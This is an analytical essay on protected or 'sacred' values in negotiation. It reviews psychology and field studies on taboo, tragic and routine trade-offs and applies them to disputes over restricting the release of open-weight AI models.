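Advocates may also say "never" because it helps them bargain, though the tactic works best when it stops short of a complete refusal. Suppose a government wants developers to hold back weights for six months but would accept two, and the advocates would accept up to four. Any delay between two and four months is better for both sides than no agreement. If the advocates convince the government that their principles forbid anything over two months, they get two. If they convince it that their principles forbid any delay, the talks fail and both sides lose.

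Sincere advocates have as much incentive to sound immovable as those who are bluffing, so the other side learns little when one says "never" in a negotiation. It learns more from the same answer in an anonymous questionnaire. Stallman's principles are also much older than any proposal to restrict AI models, so he can't have invented them for this negotiation.

Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) suggested in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* that people may sincerely refuse to trade on an issue when they can do so without losing much, but trade on it otherwise. They called such issues "pseudo-sacred" and tested the idea on 212 business students in negotiation classes.

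The students negotiated in pairs. One played a lumber company with the right to cut four groves, and the other played a Native American tribe that held the land sacred. They had to agree on how many groves the company would cut, whether it would clear them or take only the most valuable trees, and how many educational facilities it would build for the tribe. Before the meeting, some students were told to write as passionately as they could about the principles at stake. The others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation.

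Tenbrunsel and her colleagues also varied how likely each side thought it was to lose in court, where the dispute would go without a deal. In half of the pairs, each side believed it had only a 25% chance of losing, which made court a strong alternative to agreement. In the rest, each side believed it had a 75% chance of losing.

| | Strong alternative, wrote on principles | Strong alternative, wrote on approach | Weak alternative, wrote on principles | Weak alternative, wrote on approach |
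|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached no agreement | 21% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Joint outcome (common scale, in millions) | 5.20 | 5.57 | 5.48 | 5.10 |
| How much they liked the opponent, from 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.29 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| How credible they found the opponent, from 1 to 7 | 4.00 | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.58 |

When negotiators had strong alternatives to a deal, writing about principles led to more failed negotiations, worse deals and more dislike. When their alternatives were weak, none of the differences was statistically significant. Tenbrunsel and colleagues concluded that people stand on principle when they have a strong alternative to a deal.

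Each condition had only about 25 pairs, so 21% is about five failed negotiations and 4% is one. The students were also playing roles, in a class that taught them to make deals. A more serious problem is that the scoring sheet gave the sacred land a point value, which made it hard for the students to treat the land as priceless. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove the company cleared and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities exactly offset the loss of one grove. Under this scoring, the best joint result was for the company to harvest all four groves selectively and build four facilities.

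Even a true absolutist, such as a tribal negotiator who cares only about how many groves survive, would have behaved differently in the two conditions. With a 25% chance of losing all four in court, she expects to lose one, so she should reject any deal that gives up two. With a 75% chance, she expects to lose three, so giving up two is an improvement. She gives up groves only to save others, so her flexibility does not make the value pseudo-sacred. Only a negotiator who refused to take any part in the cutting would behave the same way in both conditions.

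Open-weights advocates have had a strong alternative to agreement. After the White House exempted open-weight models from its testing programme in August 2026, they could refuse every proposal and still publish. Their refusals in that period are poor evidence of what they would do if Congress were about to pass a prohibition. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recommend asking negotiators to appraise their alternatives more realistically. Here, that could mean asking advocates what kind of law they would expect after a serious attack with an open-weight model. But the researchers' experiment changed both sides' alternatives together, so it can't show whether weakening only the advocates' position would make agreement more likely.

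### How threats might harden a preference

A government could also weaken the advocates' alternative by threatening a ban, but that might backfire if threats turn ordinary preferences into protected values. In *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012) looked for this effect among young Palestinians.

Interviewers asked 600 of them in 2006, 2007 and 2008 how often they prayed and went to a mosque, and whether Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In 2011, when the participants were between 12 and 18, interviewers asked them about compromise on three issues. Large majorities said Palestinians should not even think about compromising, however great the benefits: 90% on sovereignty over East Jerusalem, 84% on the refugees' right of return and 87% on recognising the right of the Jewish people to Israel. On the first two issues, religious practice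 was more strongly associated with refusing to consider compromise among participants who perceived a greater threat. The researchers found no such pattern on the third.

This is weak evidence that threat hardens values. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation. They measured protected values only once, at the end, so they could not see anyone's preference become protected. They also tested the prediction that threat strengthens the effect of religious ritual, so they did not find that threat hardens values by itself.

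They did run one experiment on ritual, with 56 Americans. People asked about their religious practice beforehand refused money to change sides on an average of 15.9 of 20 issues, compared with 13.5 for people asked afterwards. With so few people, a difference that size could fairly easily be chance.

Open-weights advocates have no obvious equivalent of prayer, although Sheikh and colleagues think secular rituals could probably have the same effect. Stallman asks supporters to refuse, and to explain why, whenever someone invites them to run a nonfree program. Repeated public refusals might turn a preference into a firmer commitment, but that is a guess. The threat also differs, because a release restriction endangers a practice and perhaps a livelihood, while the Palestinian participants were asked about their people's safety.

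If threats do harden values, they should have the most effect on people who still argue from consequences and the least on people who already hold an absolute rule. Imprecise talk of bans would then do harm, because a developer who reads that the government wants to ban open models may feel threatened even when the rule concerns the use of Chinese models and would never have affected her work.

The July letter's rapid growth suggests that talk of a ban can mobilise people, but not that it made openness a protected value for any of them. Although the evidence is weak, officials would lose little by making clear that a narrow rule is narrow.

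### A survey that would settle the share

Researchers could measure the share of absolutists directly. They would randomly sample people who have published models or contributed code on Hugging Face and GitHub. Members of the Free Software Foundation and similar bodies would form a separate group. To identify principled advocates, the researchers would ask whether restricting open weights would be wrong even if openness brought no practical benefit. Answers should be anonymous so that respondents gain nothing by posturing.

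The main question could adapt the one put to the Palestinian participants. It would describe one restriction, such as a six-month delay, along with a great benefit, such as preventing an epidemic. The Palestinian version had no answer for people who would discuss a compromise but always reject it, so the new one needs four:

- I do not object to this restriction.
- I would accept it if the benefits were great enough.
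- I would discuss it, but no benefit could make me accept it.
- Nobody should even discuss it, however great the benefits.

Respondents would answer separately for each form of restriction, because someone who rejects a prohibition may accept a delay. Those who chose either of the last two answers would then try to think of a case that justified the restriction, and answer again. The researchers would count only people who still said "never" as absolutists.

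Asking only about money would not be enough. In another of Sheikh and colleagues' studies, 334 Americans considered 31 pairs of opposing statements, on topics ranging from belief in God to a preference for Mac or PC. On average, they refused to change sides on 22 of the pairs for any sum. Earlier work by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues, who designed the list, found that such refusals strongly predicted whether people would give up the value for real money. The new survey could include a similar check by offering some respondents real money to sign a public statement supporting a delay.

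Surveying about 400 principled advocates would be enough. If half of them were absolutists, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about five percentage points. The researchers could test the effect of threats by having half of the 400 read a news report about a proposed ban before answering. With 200 people per group, a difference of less than about ten points between the groups could be due to chance. A larger worry is that people with the firmest views may be the most eager to reply, so the researchers should send reminders and check whether late responders say "never" less often.

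## Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

Psychologists classify trade-offs by what lies on each side of the exchange. In a taboo trade-off, someone gives up a protected value for money or another ordinary good. In a tragic trade-off, two protected values conflict and someone must give one up. In a routine trade-off, both sides are ordinary goods, as when a person pays for groceries. A developer who would never withhold a model for money might withhold one to stop an epidemic, and might wait two months for a test without feeling she had given anything up. The same release restriction can belong to any of these classes, depending on what officials offer for it and what the model can do.

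### Why some exchanges offend

Some comparisons are simply hard to make, but difficulty does not explain why people get angry when someone asks what their children are worth. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the anger to the relationship that the question disturbs. They argue that people run their dealings with each other by four sets of rules:

- Under communal sharing, members of a group take what they need and nobody keeps accounts, as in a close family.
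- Under authority ranking, people defer to those above them, as soldiers defer to officers.
- Under equality matching, people keep turns and favours in balance, as in a car pool.
- Under market pricing, people compare unlike things by ratios such as prices, wages and rents.

The rules for a meal depend on the relationship. A restaurant guest who leaves without paying breaks the rules, and so does a son who asks his mother for the bill after a family dinner. His offer to pay hurts because it treats her care as something she sells. A colleague who cooks for you expects an invitation in return, not cash. Part of some relationships is that people don't make certain comparisons, so a parent who works out a price for her child has already failed as a parent, even if she then refuses to sell.

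Fiske and Tetlock expect more outrage the further apart the two sets of rules are in the list. They predict that putting a price on something that belongs to communal sharing will offend most, while offering a friend money for her turn in the car pool is merely tactless. Direction matters too, since people may buy a birthday present but are not supposed to sell one they received. Most of this is hypothesis, supported by examples from several cultures and some pilot data. Cultures also change the rules. During the American Civil War, a rich man could legally pay someone to serve in the army for him, which most Americans would now find wrong.

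Nothing inherent in model weights rules out selling them, and closed developers sell access to theirs every day. But a contributor who regards published models as a commons would be applying communal sharing, and an offer of payment to withhold a model should offend her badly. Other contributors may apply equality matching, where someone who shares improvements expects others to do the same. If the theory is right, they would find the same payment more crass than evil. Nobody seems to have tested which rules open-weights advocates apply.

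### What political activists would not sell

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services. They also judged nine trades that the researchers expected to be taboo, including the sale of votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. An index of outrage combined the students' anger, their opinion of anyone who would permit the trade, and their wish to shun or punish such people. The index averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

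The researchers also predicted "moral cleansing", meaning that people who have merely thought about a taboo trade will want to reaffirm the value it threatens. They asked the students whether they would volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half of the students answered before they saw the list of trades and half afterwards. Average willingness was 4.35 before the list and 5.68 after it among liberals, and 4.48 and 5.46 among conservatives. The order made no difference to the socialists, who were keen to volunteer either way, or to the libertarians, who saw little wrong with the idea. The researchers acknowledge that the list may simply have made the sale of adoption rights seem like a live political threat.

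The libertarians hardly reacted to the taboo trades. In their written comments, they reserved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify new regulation. Twelve students is a very small sample, but the result matters here because some defenders of open weights argue from liberty. One of them might see nothing shameful in a paid contract between consenting parties but be furious about a compulsory safety test. A negotiator could misjudge such an advocate by assuming that an offer of money would offend them more than a testing requirement.

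### The cost of thinking it over

In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages resources at a hospital. In the taboo versions, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and another boy who is equally sick. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it only after thinking for a long time. The table shows the average outrage at his decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

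| What Robert decided | Quickly | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a life: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Money or a life: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One life or another: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| One life or another: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers judged Robert more harshly if he hesitated when money was at stake, even if he saved the child in the end, but more favourably if he hesitated over which of two boys to save, whichever boy he saved. They presumably took hesitation over the money as a sign that he had been tempted, and hesitation over the boys as a sign that he respected both of them. Readers were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign when he had hesitated over the money (5.33) than when he had decided quickly (4.46).

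When Robert thought for a long time before saving Johnny, he scored 3.43, which is below the middle of the scale and close to his scores for long thought in the tragic versions. He mostly lost the credit he would have earned by refusing the taboo trade at once, so the result doesn't show that people condemn everyone who considers such a trade. The stories also varied the time he took and the difficulty he felt together, so the experiment cannot show which of them bothered readers.

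There seems to be no direct replication of either experiment. Tetlock and colleagues found moral cleansing again in later experiments in the same paper, on insurance prices linked to race and on challenges to Christian belief. Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* reports two experiments on how such choices feel to the person who makes them. They argued that a protected value can make a decision easier, because its holder rules the trade out without weighing it. They found that difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns across the three kinds of trade-off. This supports the distinction between the three kinds, but not the claim that observers punish long deliberation.

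If observers do punish leaders for taking time to consider a material offer, advocacy organisations have a reason to refuse such offers quickly and in public. Suppose the board of a free-software charity studied a government's offer for three months and then declined it. Some members might trust the board less than if it had declined the same afternoon. A fast refusal may therefore reflect what the leaders think their members expect, and a negotiator may learn little from it about the leaders' own views.

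Leaders who are honest about the drawbacks of their position may also lose their supporters' trust. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a commentary on Tetlock's research, describes a study in which students judged politicians who defended their stance on abortion in different ways. The more complex a politician's account of the trade-off, the less his own side trusted and respected him. The other side gave politicians with complex accounts little credit for fairness, and only deeply ambivalent students preferred them. An open-weights advocate who admits that some models may be too dangerous to publish could face the same reaction.

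### When a taboo trade stops looking like one

In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) claims that people "often acquiesce" in a taboo trade when someone redescribes it as a tragic or routine one. Research on markets for organs and adoption suggests that a negotiator would need more than better wording to get people to accept such a trade.

*Tetlock and Taboo* reports that about 90% of respondents in one set of studies opposed markets in organs and babies. They feared that the rich would get them all, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that society had not tried other solutions. Researchers then asked whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every alternative to a market had failed. Opposition fell, but 60% still objected. Those who changed their minds were responding to a different proposal, which added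 vouchers and a guaranteed income, rather than to a new description of the original one.

In the story of Robert's hospital, one more fact could have turned a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. Readers learned that the $1 million could go to better equipment and higher salaries, and most of them seem to have seen a choice between money and a child. If the story had added that the equipment would save ten other children, there would have been lives on both sides. Robert could make that argument only if it were true, and a reader who later found out that the equipment wouldn't save those children would have good reason to be angrier than before.

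The choice of words matters when several descriptions are accurate. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that a society could ban organ sales but still give donors money to honour their public spirit or compensate them for their sacrifice. The donor might receive the same sum as a seller, but the payment would carry a different meaning. The field evidence on payment bears on whether people with protected values accept such distinctions in real conflicts.

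### One model and three requests

Suppose the head of the small laboratory does hold openness as a protected value. Her new model is ready, and an official asks her not to publish the weights.

If he offers her a $20 million government contract in return, the trade is taboo. She would have to put a price on the public's access to the model, and other developers might think less of her for asking for a week to consider it. The trade is still taboo if he raises the offer to $40 million or calls the contract a partnership, as long as she gets it only by withholding the model. If she replies that she would do it for $10 billion, that may not be her actual price. *What's bad is easy* points out that people who object to a survey question sometimes protest by naming enormous sums.

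The purpose of the money is decisive. If she had already chosen to wait, and the government paid only for the extra work of testing, the money would cover an expense. She could check this by asking whether she would still be paid if she published after the tests.

Now suppose the official offers no money. He reports that testers have watched the model guide untrained people through the production of a dangerous pathogen, and says that withholding it would prevent deaths. Openness now conflicts with human life, and the choice is tragic, provided that several things are true:

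- The model gives would-be attackers substantial help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
- Withholding it would keep that help from them, which it would not do if an equally capable model were already free to download.
- No smaller step would be enough, such as removing the dangerous material from the training data and training the model again.

If any of these three claims is false, the advocate would give up openness and save few lives or none, whatever the official calls the trade-off. Testers can investigate all three, though they will seldom be certain. She is not evading the moral question when she asks for proof, because the evidence determines whether she has to choose between openness and saving lives.

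Even if the choice is truly tragic, she need not withhold the model. Readers of the hospital story were about equally critical of Robert whether he saved Johnny (3.72 on average) or the other boy (3.81). Similarly, she might publish because vaccine researchers need the weights, and thoughtful observers might respect that. A tragic choice lets her deliberate without disgrace, which she could not do when the official offered a contract.

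Finally, suppose he asks her to wait sixty days while an outside laboratory tests the model. This could be a routine trade-off of time for information, since developers often wait before publishing, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. But it stays routine only if the wait has a fixed end and she decides what happens afterwards. If the official can extend the wait or refuse permission, she is accepting the government's authority to decide whether the weights are ever released, which her protected value may forbid.

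She has some reason to worry about extensions. Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment in which people played drug regulators deciding on a drug that would save hundreds of lives but kill some patients through side effects. When they were publicly accountable for the decision, many more of them wanted to postpone it for a year, the longest delay allowed, although they knew a safer drug would almost certainly not appear in that time. A real official who fears blame could extend a test for the same reason. Setting a date on which the restriction lapses unless the testers report a specific danger would address this worry better than assuring her that the delay is minor.

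Requiring closed developers to wait before launching comparable models would also help. A delay for open models alone takes money and market position from her and gives them to her rivals. Under equality matching, she could fairly object to that even if she had no protected value at stake.

### Protected values on the side of restriction

Supporters of release restrictions can have protected values too. Someone may believe that nobody should ever publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, however useful the model is otherwise. No known study has measured how common this belief is, or how many people who state it would maintain it under questioning. But the belief is about protecting human life, and the hospital experiment suggests how people react when someone weighs a life against money.

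To a person with this value, the July letter's arguments about lower costs and more competition can sound like Robert's decision to keep the million for salaries. The signatories would reject the comparison, because they also argued that open models make people safer. Advocates of openness who regard control over their own computers as a freedom can feel similarly insulted if an official describes it as a business preference that the government can compensate them for.

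Some compromises could offend both sides. For example, a law might let a developer publish any model, however dangerous, once it has bought enough insurance to compensate the victims of an attack. An economist might admire this law because it makes developers pay for the risks they create. But a supporter of restriction could object that it puts a price on people's deaths, and an open-weights advocate could object that it charges a fee for permission to share. Both would be refusing a taboo trade-off, so a negotiator who adjusted the premium would please neither.

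Fiske and Tetlock propose that each member of a group work out at least one solution under each of the four sets of rules and defend it to the others, so that the group doesn't fix on a single kind of solution. For dangerous models, laboratories might pool their testing tools under communal sharing, and an agency might be able to order a test under authority ranking. Open and closed models might face the same waiting period under equality matching, and market pricing might lead to the insurance scheme. The exercise could at least reveal which options each side finds insulting before anyone makes a formal offer. Fiske and Tetlock expect it to work better than ordinary political bargaining, but they report no trial of it.

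The value against publishing dangerous models may also give way in a tragic conflict. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that taboos on certain weapons can stop restraining individuals when they conflict with other norms, and examines the case of the American general George Marshall. By analogy, a person who would never publish a model with dangerous biological knowledge might do so in an epidemic if releasing the weights were the fastest way to get a treatment to hospitals. The same epidemic could persuade the head of the laboratory to withhold a different model. Both would be putting lives ahead of a rule about publication, and they could argue about which decision saves more people.

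Both sides would still have to agree on what counts as help. An ordinary biology textbook helps a little with making a biological weapon, and few supporters of restriction want to ban textbooks. Someone who says "never publish a model that helps" therefore has to say how much help is too much, for whom, and compared with what. Advocates who accept the pathogen example have to answer the same questions before they can say which models they would withhold.

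## Why offers of payment can backfire and symbolic concessions can help

The student activists and the readers of the hospital story judged exchanges they would probably never face. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked people in a violent conflict about deals over their own land, holy places and rights. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* reports their surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

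Adding money or another benefit to a peace deal made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence, while other participants reacted in the opposite way. Absolutists became less angry when the adversary gave up a protected claim of its own, even though absolutists gained nothing practical from it.

### Six deals in three versions

All the participants opposed compromise on the survey's issues, so the researchers had to find out who would oppose it whatever was offered in return. Among settlers, 46% said that Jews must not surrender any of the Land of Israel, whatever they would gain by it. Among students, 54% took the same absolute position on both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80% of the refugees took that position on the right of return.

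Each survey included two experiments, each with its own deal for a Jewish and a Palestinian state. A random third of participants read the basic deal, another third read it with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession.

| Group | Compromise in every version | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
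| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises that the right of return is legitimate, but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
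| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises that the right of return is legitimate |

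The researchers chose symbolic concessions that would not change the practical terms. For example, the basic version of the settlers' first deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees. If the Palestinians also gave up the right of return, nobody would live anywhere different, so a settler who cared only about practical results should have had no reason to like the deal better.

### What the added benefits did

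Among students and settlers, added benefits raised absolutists' anger and their support for violent opposition, but lowered both among non-absolutists. This difference appeared in every experiment with students and settlers. Absolutist refugees reacted like the other absolutists, but Ginges and colleagues report no comparison with the few refugees who were not absolutists.

The researchers had predicted this result. They argued that people follow a moral rule against measuring a protected value on the same scale as money, and that a larger incentive makes the measuring more obvious. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod write that people see the offer as an insult rather than a compromise.

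Raising a rejected offer is a mistake if larger incentives do more harm. The 2007 experiments did not vary the amount, but *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2005 survey in which the same team did. Palestinians read about a martyr's family that requested compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. They generally disapproved, and they disapproved more of larger sums, whether or not they supported suicide attacks. The survey only indirectly supports the idea that bigger bribes cause more anger, because nobody in the story was trying to buy a concession, and a family that asks for a million dinars may simply seem greedy.

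Two of the added benefits in the 2007 deals were not money but promises to settlers and refugees that their people would live in peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence. These promises did not make the deals less offensive to absolutists, though one might expect saving lives to make the choice tragic instead of taboo. Absolutists may not have believed the promises. The basic deals also already offered peace, so the added promise may mainly have reminded them that they were giving up a right in return for comfort. An official who asks the head of the small laboratory to withhold her model "in return for a safer society" could get the same reaction if she doubts the danger.

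The source of the money also doesn't seem to matter much. The students considered payments from Israel, their adversary, while the settlers and refugees considered payments from the United States or the European Union. Absolutists reacted badly in both cases. An advocate who would resent a closed AI company's offer to pay her to withhold a model may therefore resent the same offer from a charitable foundation.

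### What the symbolic concessions did

Symbolic concessions reduced anger among absolutists in all three populations. Ginges and colleagues found that, among absolutist students, a symbolic concession multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518. If 20 in every 100 would have reacted this strongly to the basic deal (odds of 20 to 80), about 11 in every 100 would do so with the concession.

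Among settlers, a symbolic concession reduced the odds of intense support for a violent response by 75%. Among refugees, it reduced the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack by about 48%. The results for violence were less consistent than those for anger. The researchers report no fall in students' support for violence, and the fall in settlers' average support narrowly missed statistical significance.

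Participants who read about a concession did not seem more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. The researchers checked this because the concessions could have had practical value, if an adversary who gives up a claim is less likely to break the agreement later.

However, the experiments measured outrage and support for violence, not agreement, so a student could have become less angry about a deal and still voted against it. Interviews with leaders in June 2006 suggest a similarly limited role for symbolic acts. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men treated the gesture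 as a condition for bargaining, and each wanted the other side to make it.

### How far to trust these results

The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. Allowing for a difference in either direction would double the p values. The backfire result would still be strong, because the p values for the contrast between absolutists and others would be at most 0.013, up from 0.0065. The p value for the fall in settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.12.

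These tests for backfire compared absolutists with non-absolutists, and the two groups would differ even if the absolutists hardened only slightly, as long as the non-absolutists softened a lot. Charts in the article show that the absolutists did harden, but the text doesn't say by how much, so a negotiator can't learn the size of the effect from it.

The deals were also hypothetical, and some of the answers on violence were predictions about what other members of the group would support. People who say that an offer disgusts them may behave differently when a government actually makes it. But the issues were central to the participants' lives, which makes the results more relevant to committed advocates than those of most earlier experiments with American students.

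The setting was very different from a dispute about software. Israelis and Palestinians had killed each other over these issues for decades, and an apology for that history may matter more than any statement about model weights could. Independent researchers don't seem to have repeated the experiments, and most of the follow-up work comes from the same group of colleagues.

*Topology of a Gordian Knot* (Assouline and Trager, 2015), a preliminary draft, describes a related test by researchers outside that group. In October 2014, interviewers approached 1,054 Palestinian adults with a hypothetical deal on Jerusalem that included shared sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif, or Temple Mount. Some participants heard that the Palestinian leadership had conceded the point, and others that it had forced Israel to compromise. The terms were identical, but 24% approved in the first case and 48% in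 the second. Support from two senior Muslim clerics raised approval from 24% to 36%.

Another group heard about a better deal with full Palestinian sovereignty over the site, and they were no more likely to approve than people who heard the ordinary deal without any framing. But this comparison is weak because many people refused to answer or would not listen to the description, which left only 384 usable responses. About a tenth of these, fewer than 40, would have come from people who heard the better deal. The researchers also didn't ask who held a protected value, so they could not test for backfire.

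If the result carries over to open weights, how officials announce a restriction could matter as much as its terms. Suppose open and closed developers both agree to a sixty-day test before release. Advocates might accept the test more readily if officials described it as a rule that open developers had forced on their closed rivals, rather than as a concession by open developers. Officials could say this only if it were true, and closed developers would then have to explain a defeat to their supporters instead.

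### Nuclear energy in Iran

People have been devoted to land and holy places for centuries, whereas open weights are a recent technology. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues studied whether offers also backfire when the protected object is new and technical, in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010). They recruited 1,418 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran, and 193 (14%) said Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy "no matter how great the benefits".

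In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion in economic aid for Iran. A third threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they approved of the deal and predicted how angry the Iranian people would be if their government accepted it.

The $40 billion and the sanctions had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Participants with the protected value approved less of a deal when it included either one, and expected it to cause more anger. The evidence for lower approval was weak (one-tailed p = 0.04, or 0.08 two-tailed), while the evidence for more anger was clearer. The results did not change after controlling for how misleading each participant thought the deal was, so suspicion doesn't seem to explain them. *Emerging sacred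 values*, a smaller study by the same group (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), also suggested a backfire effect, but it didn't separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

In a second experiment, 579 Iranians considered the same deals with nuclear weapons in place of nuclear energy. A similar share (13%) held the protected value, but the money and the threat made no significant difference to their responses. This is a problem for the theory, because in 2007 Ginges and colleagues had mentioned obtaining a nuclear weapon as an example of an idea that people might come to hold as a protected value.

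Dehghani and colleagues suggest that energy mattered more because Iranians connected it with sovereignty, respect and religious duty, and participants did rate energy higher than weapons on these points. But only 75 people held the protected value about weapons, so that experiment could easily have missed a backfire of the same size. A direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference between energy and weapons, so the researchers haven't shown that offers backfire only for energy.

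Settlers and students without a protected value became less opposed when the researchers added a benefit, so an offer could win over part of the audience. In Iran, the offer angered a minority, and people without a protected value did not respond to either the money or the threat.

The basic deal already required a concession from Israel as well as Iran, and adding money still made things worse. An official who has won an important gesture from a closed AI company should therefore be wary of adding a payment to the offer. The comparison is imperfect because Israel's concession had practical value for Iran and was not just symbolic.

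### When refusal costs money

In the field surveys, participants lost nothing by rejecting an offer. Studies in the United States have used real money, although they measured moral conviction instead of protected values. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found in three studies that people with stronger moral convictions were more opposed to compromise, less supportive of politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. This was true of both economic and social issues, so a dry subject such as software licensing could presumably provoke the same reactions.

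Ryan tested whether people would give up material gains. He surveyed about 1,300 Americans on cuts to Social Security, the public pension programme, then offered them money on the condition that a group on the other side would also receive some. Participants could take $4 and send $5 to the opponents, take less and send less, or take and send nothing. When the opponents were the conservative Tea Party Patriots, 65% took nothing and 21% took the full $4. When they were a progressive campaign committee, 44% took nothing and 32% took the full amount.

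People with stronger moral conviction were more likely to refuse the money, but the association was only borderline significant once Ryan controlled for how extreme their views were. Refusing also meant giving up only $4 and kept $5 from the opponents, so a strong but ordinary preference could explain the choice.

The experiment does resemble one problem with paying only open developers to wait. The head of the small laboratory might turn down $1 million to delay a release because the delay would let a closed rival earn $5 million.

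In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) ran three experiments in which people bargained over political policies for real payoffs. Participants with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively, which the researchers think helps explain why some political issues are harder to settle than others. This makes it more credible that people stay stubborn when real money is at stake. But neither this study nor Ryan's separate work compared the same deal with and without an added benefit, so neither tests whether an offer makes people more stubborn than before.

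### When payment removes a reason to agree

Payment can also reduce support among people who have no protected value at stake. For a study published in 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed residents of a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. About half said they would accept the site. When the interviewers added an offer of annual compensation, only about a quarter said they would.

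Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this crowding out. Residents had been willing to accept the site out of duty to their country, and the payment removed that reason by turning a civic question into a commercial one. Backfire instead affects people who were already opposed. The offer gives them another reason to refuse because it insults a value they won't trade.

Opposition would rise in both cases, but crowding out affects different advocates. A developer who would wait sixty days for a safety test out of public spirit has no absolute objection to waiting. If the government offers her $50,000, she may start to see the delay as a paid service and decide that the price is too low. The government could avoid this by asking for her help before mentioning money, but an absolutist would refuse either way.

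In principle, a large enough payment can make up for a lost sense of duty, but an absolutist should reject any amount. In practice, the difference is hard to observe, because higher offers persuaded almost none of the Swiss residents who had turned down the first one. To identify the absolutists, researchers would have to ask people about protected values before making an offer, as Ginges and Dehghani did.

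### When an audience is mixed

An offer to open-weights advocates would reach absolutists and non-absolutists together. Let p be the share of absolutists, r the average rise in their opposition after the offer, and f the average fall in everyone else's. Average opposition then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × f.

It rises only if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × f, which means p is greater than f / (r + f).

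Suppose an offer raises opposition among absolutists by one point on a seven-point scale and lowers it among everyone else. The more it lowers opposition among the others, the larger the share of absolutists needed for average opposition to rise. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either change among open-weights advocates.

| Fall among the others, in points | Opposition rises if the share of absolutists is above |
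|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

If a payment always raised absolutists' opposition by as much as it lowered everyone else's, it would slightly lower average opposition among the settlers, 46% of whom were absolutists, and slightly raise it among the students, 54% of whom were. The Iranian experiment on energy resembles the last row, because the non-absolutists did not respond to the offer. When they don't respond (f = 0), even a few absolutists are enough for an offer to increase average opposition.

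An offer that increases average opposition could still win a majority vote in a legislature or among an organisation's members. An absolutist who moves from firm opposition to fury still casts only one vote against, while someone who moves from mild opposition to mild support changes sides.

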